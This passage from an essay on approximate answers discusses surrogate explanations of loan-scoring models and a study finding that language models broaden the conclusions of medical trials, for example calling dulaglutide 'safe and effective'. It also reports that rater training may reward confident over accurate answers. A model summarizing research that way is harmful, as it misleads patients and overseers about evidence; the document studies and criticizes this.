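It also gives a reasonable result for the parent who tells a toddler that the electric socket bites. Sperber and Wilson argue in *Façons de parler* that literal, approximate and metaphorical speech differ only in how approximate they are. An older child who takes "bites" as a metaphor learns, correctly, that touching the socket will hurt, but a toddler who thinks the socket has teeth has been told something false. Similarly, a physicist can read Bohr's orbits as a way to calculate energies, while a pupil may read them as a description of the atom.

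The speaker can't always know how the asker will read an answer. In Spanish, *billón* means a million million, so a Spanish speaker who hears in English that the universe is about 14 billion years old may take it to be a thousand times older than it is. "Fourteen thousand million" would have avoided the misreading. By the rule, the answer "14 billion" was incorrect for that asker, even though the speaker used the word properly. The speaker is to blame only if the misreading was foreseeable, for instance because the asker had already made the same mistake.

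Conclusions that the asker draws later should be treated separately from what the answer conveys, because if they all counted as part of the reading, no simplified answer could pass. The visitor who asked about walking took "It's the next stop" to mean "It isn't far", and the answer did convey that. If the visitor had asked only about trains, and remembered the answer a week later when planning a walk, the answer would still have been correct.

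Even so, people tend to remember an answer and forget the standards that went with it. The general may repeat to a geographer that France is hexagonal, which was true enough for the general but isn't for the geographer. Rough answers are safer when their wording includes their limits. The one extra word in "France is roughly hexagonal" is enough to let the next listener know not to rely on the details of the outline. For the Tube map, the equivalent would be "This shows the order of the stops, not how far apart they are."

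## A simple explanation of a refused loan

A Londoner can explain the Tube map to a visitor who misreads it, but a bank may have nobody who can fully explain why it refused someone a loan. Suppose the bank scores applications with a machine-learning model so complex that even its developers can't follow how the inputs produce a score. The bank can build a surrogate model, a much simpler model that stands in for the complex one, and use it to tell the applicant that high debt was the main reason for the refusal.

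Like the ideal gas law, a surrogate works differently from the thing it describes and sometimes gives different results. Critics conclude that it can't explain the refusal. Defenders reply that scientists explain things with false models all the time.

### Fitting a surrogate to one decision

One influential method, LIME, explains a single decision at a time. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work on any model, because it needs only the model's outputs. For a loan, the procedure is roughly this:

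1. Make altered copies of the application, for example with less debt or more income.
2. Run each copy through the bank's model and record the score, f.
3. Give each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the real application and σ controls how quickly the weights fall with distance.
4. Choose a few important features, and find the linear formula g in those features that makes the weighted sum of (f − g)² as small as possible.

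Suppose the bank's model scores risk from 0 to 100, and the bank refuses anyone who scores above 50. An applicant scores 70. The table shows six altered copies of the application, with $5,000 as the unit of distance and σ = 2. (In practice LIME uses random copies, often thousands of them.)

| Application | Score from the bank's model | Weight | Score from the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| As submitted | 70 | 1.00 | 67 |
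| $5,000 less debt | 58 | 0.78 | 55 |
| $5,000 more debt | 78 | 0.78 | 79 |
| $10,000 less debt | 30 | 0.37 | 43 |
| $10,000 more debt | 82 | 0.37 | 91 |
| $5,000 less income | 73 | 0.78 | 70 |
| $5,000 more income | 67 | 0.78 | 64 |

The best-fitting formula is

g = 67.2 + 12.0d − 3.0i

where d is the change in debt and i the change in income, both in units of $5,000. Debt moves the surrogate's score four times as much as income does, so the bank tells the applicant that high debt was the main reason. If there is room for only one feature, the explanation leaves income out.

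The surrogate's scores are up to 13 points off, but it gives the same decision as the bank's model on all seven applications. It is unreliable for applications that differ more from these. With $15,000 more debt, it gives a score of 103 on a scale that stops at 100. It also implies that about $29,000 more income would secure the loan, but none of the copies changed income by that much, and extra income above some level might make no difference in the bank's model.

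Ribeiro and colleagues wanted explanations to be faithful near the decision, and warned that features important there may not matter elsewhere. But someone has to decide what counts as near. With σ = 1, more distant copies get less weight, and the effect of debt drops from 12.0 points to 10.5.

### Rudin's objection

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin wrote in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that "explanations must be wrong". If a surrogate matched the original model perfectly, the bank could use the surrogate instead. So if the bank still needs the original, a simpler surrogate must differ from it somewhere. Rudin argues that if the two agree 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong 10% of the time, and that since nobody can tell which cases those are, nobody can trust the explanation or the model behind it.

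The argument shows that a surrogate is wrong somewhere, but that may not matter to the person asking. The surrogate in the table is wrong for an applicant with $15,000 more debt, but this applicant asked about their own application. The point about trust is harder to answer, because an applicant can't check whether the surrogate is accurate in their own case.

Rudin's stronger objection is that a surrogate can give the right outputs for the wrong reasons. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts use to predict whether people will reoffend. The news organization ProPublica fitted a simple model that included race to COMPAS's scores, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so a surrogate that uses race could imitate a system that doesn't. Rudin suggests calling such results "summaries of predictions" or "trends"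 instead of explanations.

She would prefer to use models that people can read, which need no surrogate. On data from Broward County in Florida, a list of three rules predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. The list predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences. A bank with a model like that could print the full explanation on the refusal letter.

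Loans suit this proposal because Rudin finds that complex models seldom do much better than simple ones on tables of meaningful features such as debt and income. Complex models have a clearer advantage in tasks such as recognizing images. People still need to know whether a surrogate can explain anything in those tasks, and at banks that keep their complex models anyway.

### Fleisher's reply

The philosopher Will Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, sets out what he considers the best version of the objection:

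1. The surrogate doesn't compute the same function as the original model.
2. It is imperfectly faithful, so it sometimes gives different outputs.
3. An explanation with both of these faults probably doesn't provide much understanding.

He accepts the first two premises and rejects the third. The ideal gas law has both faults, but a student who learns it still comes to understand something about gases.

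Fleisher argues that LIME's falsehoods serve the same purposes as those in science. They make the model simple enough to follow. They show which factors are unimportant by setting their influence to zero, as the ideal gas law does with forces between molecules. They also let people focus on the pattern they care about, which for an applicant is usually the effect of small changes they could realistically make. He accepts that an ordinary mistake can also simplify a model, so he treats these benefits as evidence of a good idealization rather than proof.

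This seems enough to refute the claim that a surrogate can *never* explain a decision. It doesn't show that any particular surrogate succeeds, and Fleisher doesn't claim that it does. He notes that different methods often rank different features as most important for the same decision, and that successful uses may be rare for now.

The comparison is weakest for flagging, which works only for people who already know that the zero is false. An applicant who hears that income didn't matter has no reason to suspect that it mattered a little, or that a much higher income would have mattered a lot.

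Fleisher also sets a stricter standard for explanations that serve as justifications. People who are refused a loan are owed a justification, and if the bank cites low income, he writes, low income must really have driven the decision. A surrogate could therefore teach a developer something useful about the model and still not give the applicant an adequate justification.

### Sullivan's framework

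Sullivan replies that Fleisher shows what methods like LIME aim at, not whether they achieve it. Her framework for checking this is called SIDEs, for separating idealization from deceptive explanations. It has four stages:

1. *Purpose.* The bank has to decide what the explanation is for. An applicant may want to understand the refusal, contest it or find out how to get a loan next time.
2. *Idealization practice.* The method should follow a recognized way of idealizing that suits this purpose. Sullivan's working assumption is that surrogates follow Strevens's approach, which allows distortion only of things that aren't difference-makers.
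3. *Ideals and rules.* An ideal is a value behind the practice, such as isolating the difference-makers. A rule turns the ideal into a test that a surrogate can pass or fail.
4. *What users see.* The wording should make the purpose and the limits of the explanation clear to the people who receive it.

An idealization fails if it falls short at any stage or if the stages don't fit together. Suppose the applicant's age was the main cause of the refusal. A list of things the applicant can change would leave age out. Sullivan accepts such a list as advice, as long as the bank doesn't present it as the reason for the decision.

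An explanation of the refusal has to match the bank's model, whereas advice has to account for how the applicant's debt, income and savings affect one another. Sullivan reports that most methods for generating such advice don't try to represent those connections.

### Three candidate rules

Sullivan considers three ways to test whether a surrogate distorts only what makes no difference. In the formulas, b is the bank's model and e is the surrogate.

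*Map* requires the two models to give the same output for every possible application x:

∀x b(x) = e(x)

*Elimination* requires the bank's model to give the same decision after someone removes the features that the surrogate treats as irrelevant. If X is the set of all the features in the application and I is the set of supposedly irrelevant ones, then

∀Y ⊂ I, b(X − Y) = b(X)

*Prob* is a weaker version of either rule, and requires only that the chance of satisfying it exceeds some threshold t:

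∀x P(rule(x)) > t

*Map* is too strict because it would rule out the surrogate in the table over applications that nobody asked about. It is also too lenient, because it would allow a surrogate that reached every decision through the wrong features, as in Rudin's example about race.

*Elimination* is closer to what the applicant wants, since it tests the reasons for a single decision. It also covers features in groups, which matters when two features offset each other, as the size of gas molecules and the forces between them can. However, it needs a second rule, because an explanation that lists every feature treats none as irrelevant and so passes automatically. Strevens's own test avoids this by requiring the shortest list that works.

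It is also unclear what removing a feature means. Strevens's test leaves the value of a deleted factor open, but the bank's model may not run without an income figure. If the bank tries incomes within $5,000 of the real one, the applicant in the table is refused every time, so income counts as irrelevant. If it tries an income of a million dollars, the decision may change. The result depends on which incomes the bank tries, so the explanation should mention their range.

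*Prob* may suit a developer looking for common faults in the model. It suits an applicant less well, because they want the actual reason for the refusal, not one that is usually right.

### How well surrogates do

*Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) measures faithfulness by the *agreement rate*, the share of cases in which a surrogate gives the same result as the original model. It describes faithfulness and simplicity as competing aims, because a more detailed surrogate can follow the original more closely but is harder to read.

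Sullivan cites a 2019 comparison by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues in which the best method reached about 85% agreement and LIME often scored lower. This level of agreement does not satisfy *map*. She also doubts that even a probability of 80% would be high enough to show that the surrogate had found the causes of a decision.

Some tests on credit data give similar results. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) treats each explanation as a rule and checks whether the original model gives the expected result for other people who fit the rule. LIME's false positive rates were 19.78%, 15.71% and 3.33% on three datasets, while the other methods compared had no false positives.

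Sullivan knows of no experiment that tests *elimination* directly. She infers that leading methods would probably fail such a test, because small changes to the input can produce a different explanation. People can also manipulate these explanations to mislead users.

I think this is a good reason to check such explanations before trusting them, but it doesn't show that most of them are wrong. Agreement across all applicants is a harsh test for a method that fits one decision at a time. But agreement could average 85% and still be much lower among borderline applicants, who have the most reason to ask for an explanation.

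Sullivan's conclusion also depends on her assumption that surrogates follow Strevens's approach. She suggests that surrogates might work better as a set, with each method showing a different aspect of the model. That could help an auditor, but several conflicting explanations would probably leave an applicant more confused.

### A limit on nitrogen that favoured roads

Sullivan's example of a failed idealization is the nitrogen model from the Dutch health institute RIVM, which ignored deposits from roads beyond 5 kilometres but applied no such cutoff to deposits from farms. Official Dutch documents confirm the unequal treatment, but they also show that the cutoff existed before 2021 and give reasons for it other than saving computing time.

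The cutoff was part of AERIUS Calculator, a tool for deciding whether new projects may add nitrogen to protected natural areas. In the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Kröger (GroenLinks)* (2020), a set of parliamentary questions and answers, the infrastructure minister explained that two ministries had decided in 2015 to use a separate model for roads, which could account for details such as noise barriers. The minister defended the cutoff by arguing that, after a few kilometres, nobody could meaningfully trace a deposit to a single road project.

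But RIVM's own researchers Roest, van der Maas and colleagues (2021) called the limit a policy choice in *Verkenning afstandsgrens project-specifieke depositieberekeningen* and found no scientific or technical obstacle to calculating beyond it. They also pointed out that the national totals included nitrogen from roads at every distance. So the tool gave roads an advantage when officials assessed individual projects, but the national totals did not.

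The 5-kilometre cutoff left out most of what a road deposited, because only about 6% of the nitrogen oxides land within that distance, while a farm had to account for its ammonia much further away. According to Roest and colleagues, the deposit on each hectare is at least 1,700 times smaller at 5 kilometres from a source of nitrogen oxides than at 50 metres. The small deposits beyond the cutoff still add up to most of the total because they cover a much larger area.

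The government kept the idealization. Tweede Kamer papers show that the cabinet chose a limit of 25 kilometres for all projects, partly to treat different sources equally. The treatment isn't quite equal, because the limit counts a larger share of a farm's ammonia than of a road's nitrogen oxides. By RIVM's figures, about 27% of ammonia comes down within 20 kilometres of its source, compared with 11% of nitrogen oxides.

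A simplification can represent each part of an answer fairly and still distort a comparison between the parts. "Debt was the main reason" for refusing a loan is such a comparison, and a surrogate based on large changes in debt but only small changes in income will make debt look more important than it is.

### Explaining the whole model

In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, Andrés Páez prefers to start with a simple surrogate for the bank's entire model, such as a short list of rules or a small decision tree. He compares these to the toy models of science, which are too simple to be accurate but still teach people something. He objects to local methods partly because repeating the sampling can produce a different explanation of the same decision.

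A short list of rules would let an applicant see how the bank treats other people, and perhaps notice that their refusal doesn't fit. But the list would be wrong about more cases than a surrogate fitted to one decision. Páez accepts some loss of accuracy because he measures understanding partly by what users can do with the surrogate, such as drawing correct conclusions about the original model. Only studies of users can show when a decision tree has grown too large for people to use in this way.

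He also points out that the ideal gas law and van der Waals's equation both describe gases, whereas a surrogate describes another model. That model may capture useful correlations without representing what causes people to repay their loans.

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, develop this point for science. They argue that a faithful explanation of an accurate model isn't enough to show how the world works. In one example, neural networks learned to detect a respiratory infection from chest X-rays. Explanations correctly showed that the networks relied partly on the markers labeling the left and right sides of each image. Those markers predicted infection only because the positive and negative images came from different sources, and the networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals.

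Better testing wouldn't fully solve this problem. Two models could make identical predictions in every case even if only one followed the real causes. Faithful explanations of both would be equally accurate about the models, but only one would be accurate about the world. A scientist needs other evidence, such as an experiment, to tell which.

An explanation of the model is enough for someone who asks why the bank refused them, because the model made the decision. But they may take the answer to mean that debt makes people like them default, and a surrogate that is faithful to the model can't support that claim.

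### What the applicant cannot see

Sullivan thinks the ideal gas law succeeds mainly because its users know enough physics to recognize which parts are idealized. People who receive an explanation of a refused loan usually don't know how the model works, so they can't tell which parts of the explanation to ignore. The explanation could therefore mislead them even if the surrogate model behind it passed every mathematical test.

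The bank may not know where the explanation is wrong either. A physicist can compare the ideal gas law with a better equation, but LIME uses only the model's outputs, and its users may have no readable account of the model to compare it with. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested showing people an estimate of how faithful the surrogate is near their case. That would be useful, but a figure such as 90% doesn't show which part of the explanation is wrong.

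The bank can check a particular claim before making it. In the table, the application with $10,000 less debt scores 30, so the bank can truthfully say, "With $10,000 less debt and nothing else changed, our model would have approved this loan." This claim doesn't rely on the surrogate. Rudin doubts that such statements are enough for important decisions, partly because the smallest change that would help differs from person to person. Sullivan adds that someone still has to choose which of many possible changes to mention.

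An applicant might also overlook the words "nothing else changed" and pay off $10,000 of debt by emptying a savings account. If the model counts savings too, the bank could refuse the applicant again.

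## Medical studies summarised by language models

A medical trial's conclusion usually holds only for certain patients, a certain dose and a certain length of time. Stating these limits makes a sentence longer and harder to read, and summaries of medical research often leave them out. Many people now get their summaries from language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which often omit the limits too.

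### One trial, simplified in stages

Dulaglutide is a weekly injection for type 2 diabetes. In a trial published in 2022, researchers randomly assigned 154 people aged 10 to 17 to a placebo or to one of two doses of the drug. They measured HbA1c, which reflects average blood sugar over the previous two or three months. After 26 weeks, average HbA1c had fallen by 0.6 percentage points on the lower dose and 0.9 on the higher dose, and had risen by 0.6 on the placebo. About 51% of those on the drug then had an HbA1c below 7%, a common target, compared with 14% on the placebo. The drug had no effect on body mass index, and it caused more stomach and bowel trouble than the placebo.

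| Simplified answer | What has changed |
|---|---|
| After 26 weeks, young people on dulaglutide had lower HbA1c than those on a placebo. | Omission. The doses, amounts and side effects are missing, but the sentence is true. |
| Their HbA1c was 1.4 points lower. | Approximation. The gap was 1.2 points on the lower dose and 1.5 on the higher. |
| Dulaglutide lowers blood sugar in young people with type 2 diabetes. | Overgeneralization. The claim now covers people outside the trial and has no time limit. |
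| Dulaglutide is a safe and effective treatment for them. | Overgeneralization, with a new claim about safety. |
| Dulaglutide controls their diabetes. | Overgeneralization. About half of those on the drug missed the target. |
| They should take dulaglutide. | A recommendation, which needs more than one trial to support it. |

Dropping a restriction makes a claim broader and can make it false, just as "blue light scatters more than red" becomes false when "red" is replaced with "other colours". Overgeneralizing usually involves leaving words out, so it is easy to mistake for harmless omission.

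A real model produced a sentence very close to the fourth. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, quote a summary by Meta's LLaMA 3.3 that calls dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option for improving glycaemic control in youths". The researchers who ran the original study gave the doses and the 26-week period in their conclusion, noted that body mass index hadn't changed, and made no claim about safety.

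Readability is a poor excuse for the model's inaccurate sentence, because a true one is only one word longer: "In a six-month trial, young people with type 2 diabetes had lower blood sugar on dulaglutide than on placebo."

### How often models broaden a conclusion

Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. Of these, 4,300 were summaries of abstracts and 600 were summaries of full articles. Half of the 200 abstracts came from four leading medical journals and the rest from journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. They counted a conclusion as generalized if it did at least one of these things:

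- It made a claim about a whole category without a number or a word like "many", as in "parental warmth is protective". Linguists call this a generic.
- It reported a result in the present tense.
- It recommended an action.

Two researchers classified the texts. A third, who didn't know which texts came from models, classified 100 of them and mostly agreed.

The table gives the number of generalized conclusions per 100 medical abstracts. The original abstracts had 20. The last column is for a prompt that told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies.

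| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made the summaries worse for every model that received both prompts except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to people who try not to think of a pink elephant and then can't stop, but they present the comparison as a guess that still needs testing. A third prompt, which told the models to take a deep breath and work step by step, made no significant difference overall.

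A model's temperature setting controls how random its output is. Lowering it from 0.7 to 0 reduced the odds of a generalized conclusion by 76%, but many chat websites don't let users change this setting.

Newer models mostly did worse. Meta's went from 51 to 89. OpenAI's rose from 34 to 50 and then 65, before falling to 41 with ChatGPT-4.5, which was still a research preview. Peters and Chin-Yee found no significant difference between any Claude model and the original abstracts, and recommended Claude for summarizing research. But the Claude figures also rose, from 19 to 31 to 40, which is twice the number in the originals. I wouldn't take the lack of a significant difference as proof that the newest Claude model was faithful.

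Testing ended in March 2025, and developers have released many newer models since. The figures show that a generally more capable model can still summarize less faithfully, but a patient can't use them to judge how far to trust a model released in late 2026.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, which publishes short summaries of medical studies written by specialists for other doctors. For the same 100 articles, the models' summaries were significantly more likely than the original articles to contain generalized conclusions, but the human summaries were not. According to the study's abstract, the models' summaries were "nearly five times more likely" than the human ones to contain broad generalizations.

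That phrase is itself an oversimplification. The figure behind it, 4.85, is a ratio of odds, and odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. When something is common, a ratio of odds is much larger than a ratio of probabilities. If a quarter of the human summaries had contained a broad generalization, an odds ratio of 4.85 would put the models at about 62%, or two and a half times as many. Similarly, Peters and Chin-Yee describe LLaMA 3.3 as 39 times more likely than the original abstracts to generalize, but 89 is only about four and a half times 20.

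The comparison with human experts used only GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, and left out the Claude models, which stayed closest to the abstracts. The human summaries were also a demanding standard, because specialists wrote them for doctors. Peters and Chin-Yee note that university press offices have stronger reasons to exaggerate and might do worse.

### A change of tense is not always an error

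The study measures faithfulness to the original text, and some of the changes it counts seem harmless. One abstract reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" of a certain kind of extra heartbeat. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" these heartbeats. Most readers would probably take the two sentences much the same way.

In another example, researchers reported that an operation for severely blocked leg arteries was safe and that surgeons could perform it successfully. DeepSeek called it "a safe and effective treatment option". This change is more serious, because surgeons can perform an operation successfully without curing the patient.

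The main count doesn't separate these two kinds of change. For the four older models, the number of summaries that introduced a generalized conclusion is the same under every prompt as the number that switched from past to present tense. A summary that stayed in the past tense could therefore go uncounted, even if it said "dulaglutide was safe and effective in young people". The study recommends that developers make models report results in the past tense. That would probably improve the summaries a little, but it would improve their scores more.

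Peters and Chin-Yee accept that generalizing is often justified and that readers want to know what a result means for them now. LLaMA 3.3's 89 out of 100 shows that when researchers limited their conclusions to what they observed, the model seldom did the same. The figure is not an error rate, because Peters and Chin-Yee didn't judge whether the broader claims were true or test what readers concluded from them.

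### The negligent-falsehood standard

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, proposed a general standard for what AI systems may state. They define a truthful system as one for which

∀S (states(S) ⇒ is_true(S))

A truthful system states something only if it is true, whereas an honest system states only what it believes. Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness partly because it is hard to tell what an AI system believes, and partly because training for honesty could reward a system for believing convenient falsehoods.

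A system that never states anything is perfectly truthful by this definition, so developers also have to make it useful. No useful system is always right, so in practice Evans and colleagues would penalize only *negligent falsehoods*. A statement is a negligent falsehood if it is unacceptably likely to be false and an AI system of its time could feasibly have recognized this.

Taken literally, the formula rules out every approximation, including "Their HbA1c was 1.4 points lower", which is false for both doses. But Evans and colleagues don't apply it that strictly. Judges would give each statement a score between 0 and 1. For a clear claim, the score could be the probability that it is true, and for a vague one, such as "It will happen around 2pm", a looser measure of accuracy. A group of AI systems trained to imitate the judges would also score the statement. The statement would be negligent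 only if both scores fell below a set threshold. "About 1.4 points lower" would presumably score well, although someone still has to decide how close is close enough, as with the pendulum.

To rate a whole system, Evans and colleagues suggest making severe falsehoods count for more than small ones. One option is to give each claim a penalty of

(1 − accuracy)ᵃ

where a larger *a* puts more weight on severe falsehoods. Suppose one summary contains four slightly loose figures, each with an accuracy of 0.75, and another contains one invented claim about safety with an accuracy of 0. If *a* is 1, both summaries have a total penalty of 1. If *a* is 2, the loose figures add up to only 0.25 and the invented claim still counts as 1. That seems right for a patient, who can live with a rounded number more easily than with a false assurance.

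An ambiguous statement's score is the average of the scores for its possible readings, weighted by how likely a listener is to adopt each one. "Dulaglutide controls diabetes in young people" could mean that the drug controls it in many of them, which is fairly accurate, or in nearly all of them, which is not. Suppose the first reading scores 0.9 and the second 0.1. If 80% of doctors choose the first reading, the sentence scores 0.74 for doctors. If only 40% of patients do, it scores 0.42 for patients. With a threshold of 0.6, a model could say it to a doctor but not to a patient. This is close to the rule for loose talk, that an answer should be true as the asker will understand it.

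Small changes in wording would also matter. A commenter on the forum post that introduced *Truthful AI* graded claims about whether people vaccinated against the coronavirus can infect others. "Cannot spread it to you in most cases" was not bad, "cannot spread it to you" was somewhat bad, and "can never spread it to you" was worse. Another commenter objected that the last two mean the same thing. On the first commenter's scale, "controls diabetes in about half of young people" would be fine, and "always controls diabetes in young people" would be worse than "controls diabetes in young people".

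The standard is less strict than Peters and Chin-Yee's in one respect, because it compares a statement with the world and not with the text being summarized. In November 2022 the US Food and Drug Administration approved dulaglutide for patients aged ten and over. "Dulaglutide is an effective and safe treatment option" may therefore be true, at least in the regulators' sense of "safe". But a reader who has asked for a summary will take the sentence as the researchers' conclusion, which it wasn't. Judges who considered only whether the sentence was true of the drug would miss this mistake.

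Even if the statement is false, it might not be negligent. One test Evans and colleagues suggest is whether almost all other AI systems would have made more truthful claims in the same situation. In early 2025 that test would have excused many overgeneralizations, because so many models made them. Evans and colleagues also suggest a benchmark built specifically to judge accuracy, partly because they anticipated this problem. The best models in Peters and Chin-Yee's study show that more faithful summaries were feasible.

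### Asking the AI whether it misled you

Evans and colleagues deliberately limit their standard to falsehoods, so it doesn't cover true statements that mislead, and it almost never requires a system to volunteer information. But omissions can matter a great deal. Dulaglutide belongs to the same family of drugs as Ozempic, which many people take to lose weight. A parent who reads only that young people on dulaglutide had lower blood sugar may expect weight loss too, although the trial found no effect on body mass index.

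Their remedy is to ask the AI a follow-up question, which they call *truthfulness amplification*. The parent could ask, "Would I change my mind about this drug if I spent a day reading about it?" or "Would an independent expert say this summary was misleading?" If the true answer is yes, the AI can't answer no without stating a falsehood, which the standard covers. A rule about false statements can therefore also cover omissions indirectly.

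This is a clever idea, and it takes the parent little effort. It also helps with ordinary mistakes, because a system that has got something wrong may contradict itself when asked about the same thing in several ways. But the parent has to suspect that something is missing, and the AI has to know what would change this parent's mind, which differs between a parent worried about weight and one worried about nausea. It also works only in a conversation, as Evans and colleagues acknowledge, so it doesn't help a patient who reads the summary in a leaflet.

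### Judges can reward credibility instead of truth

An institution can enforce truth only by penalizing what its judges believe to be false, so a developer who wants to pass has a reason to make systems that sound credible to those judges. Usually that means making them truthful. But if the judges share a mistake, they will penalize a system that corrects it, and if they know less than the system, they may miss its false statements.

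Evans and colleagues take this problem seriously and offer several replies:

- Judges should treat many of their rulings as provisional and keep reviewing them, so that one mistake doesn't permanently discourage a true claim.
- An AI system should be free to contradict the accepted view if it does so without overconfidence and makes clear that most experts disagree.
- Judges should understand every important topic at least as well as the systems they assess.

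The last reply was easier to give in 2021, when groups of human experts could still outperform AI on almost every question. By late 2026, AI systems were proving theorems that specialists needed time to follow. Evans and colleagues expected this eventually and suggested using trusted AI systems to assess untrusted ones. They wrote that if nobody had a reliable method by then, that would be cause for "extreme concern".

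A summary of a published trial is one of the easier cases, because a judge can compare it with the original. The objection has more force against the informal judges who help to train models. Developers commonly ask people to rate a model's answers, then train it to produce the kind the raters prefer. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that raters may prefer confident, widely applicable answers to careful, qualified ones, and that this might be why newer models overgeneralize more. They didn't test this explanation, but if it is right, training has already rewarded credibility over accuracy.

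Cautious claims can mislead too, although Evans and colleagues argue that expressing less confidence always makes a statement less likely to count as negligent. "Dulaglutide may lower blood sugar in young people" understates a clear result, and a parent could reasonably take it to mean that doctors aren't sure. Adding "may" also doesn't restore the limits that a summary has left out. Peters and Chin-Yee found that many of the broad claims in their study already contained hedges like "may" and "suggests".

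A certificate of truthfulness might also make people trust a system too much. A company that wanted to sell dulaglutide could deploy a chatbot that never stated a falsehood but didn't mention side effects unless someone asked. Patients might be more cautious with a system they had sometimes caught lying.

### Careless speech

The negligent-falsehood standard applies to one statement at a time, but some harms appear only when there are many. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, call such a harm *careless speech*, meaning answers that are plausible, helpful and confident but contain factual inaccuracies, misleading references or biased information. They worry that these "subtle mistruths" will gradually degrade what a society knows and make it more uniform.

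The dulaglutide sentence fits this description well. On its own it would probably do little harm, since a doctor has to prescribe the drug and can look up the dose. But if models summarize thousands of trials this way, people may come to think treatments in general work better, and for more patients, than the trials showed.

The errors ran mostly in one direction, so they did little to cancel each other out. In Peters and Chin-Yee's test of simple requests, ChatGPT-4o turned 48 restricted conclusions into generalized ones and only 3 generalized conclusions into restricted ones. For LLaMA 3.3 the numbers were 71 and 2. Someone who read all the summaries would get a consistently inflated view of medicine, even if no single sentence was bad enough to penalize.

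Wachter and colleagues would require language model providers to reduce careless speech and to align their models with truth through open, democratic processes. In a University of Oxford statement (2024), Wachter argued that current rules encourage companies to limit their liability and increase their profits instead of making models more truthful.

A duty on providers suits this problem better than a penalty for each statement. A regulator could require a company to measure how often its model broadens the conclusions of trials and to reduce that rate, without deciding whether any particular sentence was false. But such a duty doesn't help a model choose between two wordings of a summary, because the idea of careless speech doesn't specify how much simplification is too much.

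### What developers ask of their models

Companies also write their own rules. OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized it around five values: being faithful to what people intend, minimizing harm, being honest and transparent, supporting human agency, and acting with care. OpenAI wrote in its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, that models need to "exercise good judgment" in situations their instructions don't cover.

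According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a model is honest and transparent if it tells the truth about its knowledge, actions and uncertainty, and it supports human agency by helping people to understand, choose and act for themselves. A model that followed these values would have reason to tell the parent that the trial lasted only 26 weeks, and to avoid "they should take dulaglutide", which makes the choice for them. But the values don't determine whether it may round 1.2 and 1.5 to 1.4. The update also retired much of the detailed guidance on style, so models have to rely more on judgment in wording answers.

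The previous version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), was more specific about omissions. It told models not to mislead users by stating falsehoods or deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. The result on body mass index is such information for the parent who hopes for weight loss. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the two versions similar in philosophy and practice, but complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. His complaint is relevant here because deciding which limits of a trial to mention to a worried parent is fairly difficult.

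Anthropic takes a similar position in its constitution, which describes how it wants its Claude models to behave. In the January 2026 version, the company asks Claude not to lie or intentionally create false impressions, even through technically true statements or selective framing. Claude may choose what to emphasize, for instance out of compassion, as long as the result doesn't mislead. This covers more than the negligent-falsehood standard, because a misleading summary can break the rule even if every sentence in it is true.

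But these rules against misleading people in the 2025 Model Spec and the constitution mainly cover what a model does on purpose. If LLaMA 3.3 called dulaglutide safe only because its training had favoured confident sentences, it is hard to say it meant to mislead anyone. A rule against negligence would still apply, because it requires only that the model could have recognized the problem.

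## Testing an answer by what the asker can then work out

A parent who has read a summary of the dulaglutide trial should be able to say whether the drug is likely to help a teenager lose weight. If the parent gets this wrong, the summary may have failed even if every sentence in it is true. Stuart Armstrong's *True understanding comes from passing exams* (2017) proposed judging an AI system's explanations by this kind of test. The AI would prepare a person for an exam and get a reward if the person passed.

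Armstrong wanted to rule out answers that are true but misleading or incomprehensible. An AI might truthfully say that a plan will reduce cancer without mentioning that this is because everyone will be dead. Or it might describe the plan's effects as changes in the ratios of obscure proteins. In either case, the person couldn't answer new questions about the plan. Armstrong allows that understanding may involve more than passing exams, but he thinks passing them is a necessary part.

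### How the exam works

The exam uses two AI systems, which we can call the explainer and the examiner.

1. Both AIs start with the same beliefs about a subject, which Armstrong calls P.
2. The designers choose a very large set of yes-or-no questions about it.
3. The explainer gets extra evidence and updates its beliefs to P′.
4. The explainer talks to the person and tries to get P′ across.
5. The examiner receives one question, drawn at random from the set, and puts it into words the person can understand.
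6. The person answers yes or no, and both AIs get a reward if the answer is right.

The examiner is needed because the questions have to be precise enough for a machine, and a question about protein ratios would baffle most people.

The explainer doesn't know which question will come up, because otherwise it could just tell the person the answer. The set of questions is very large so that memorizing answers doesn't help much. Someone who memorized 1,000 answers out of a million and guessed the rest would score 50.05% on average.

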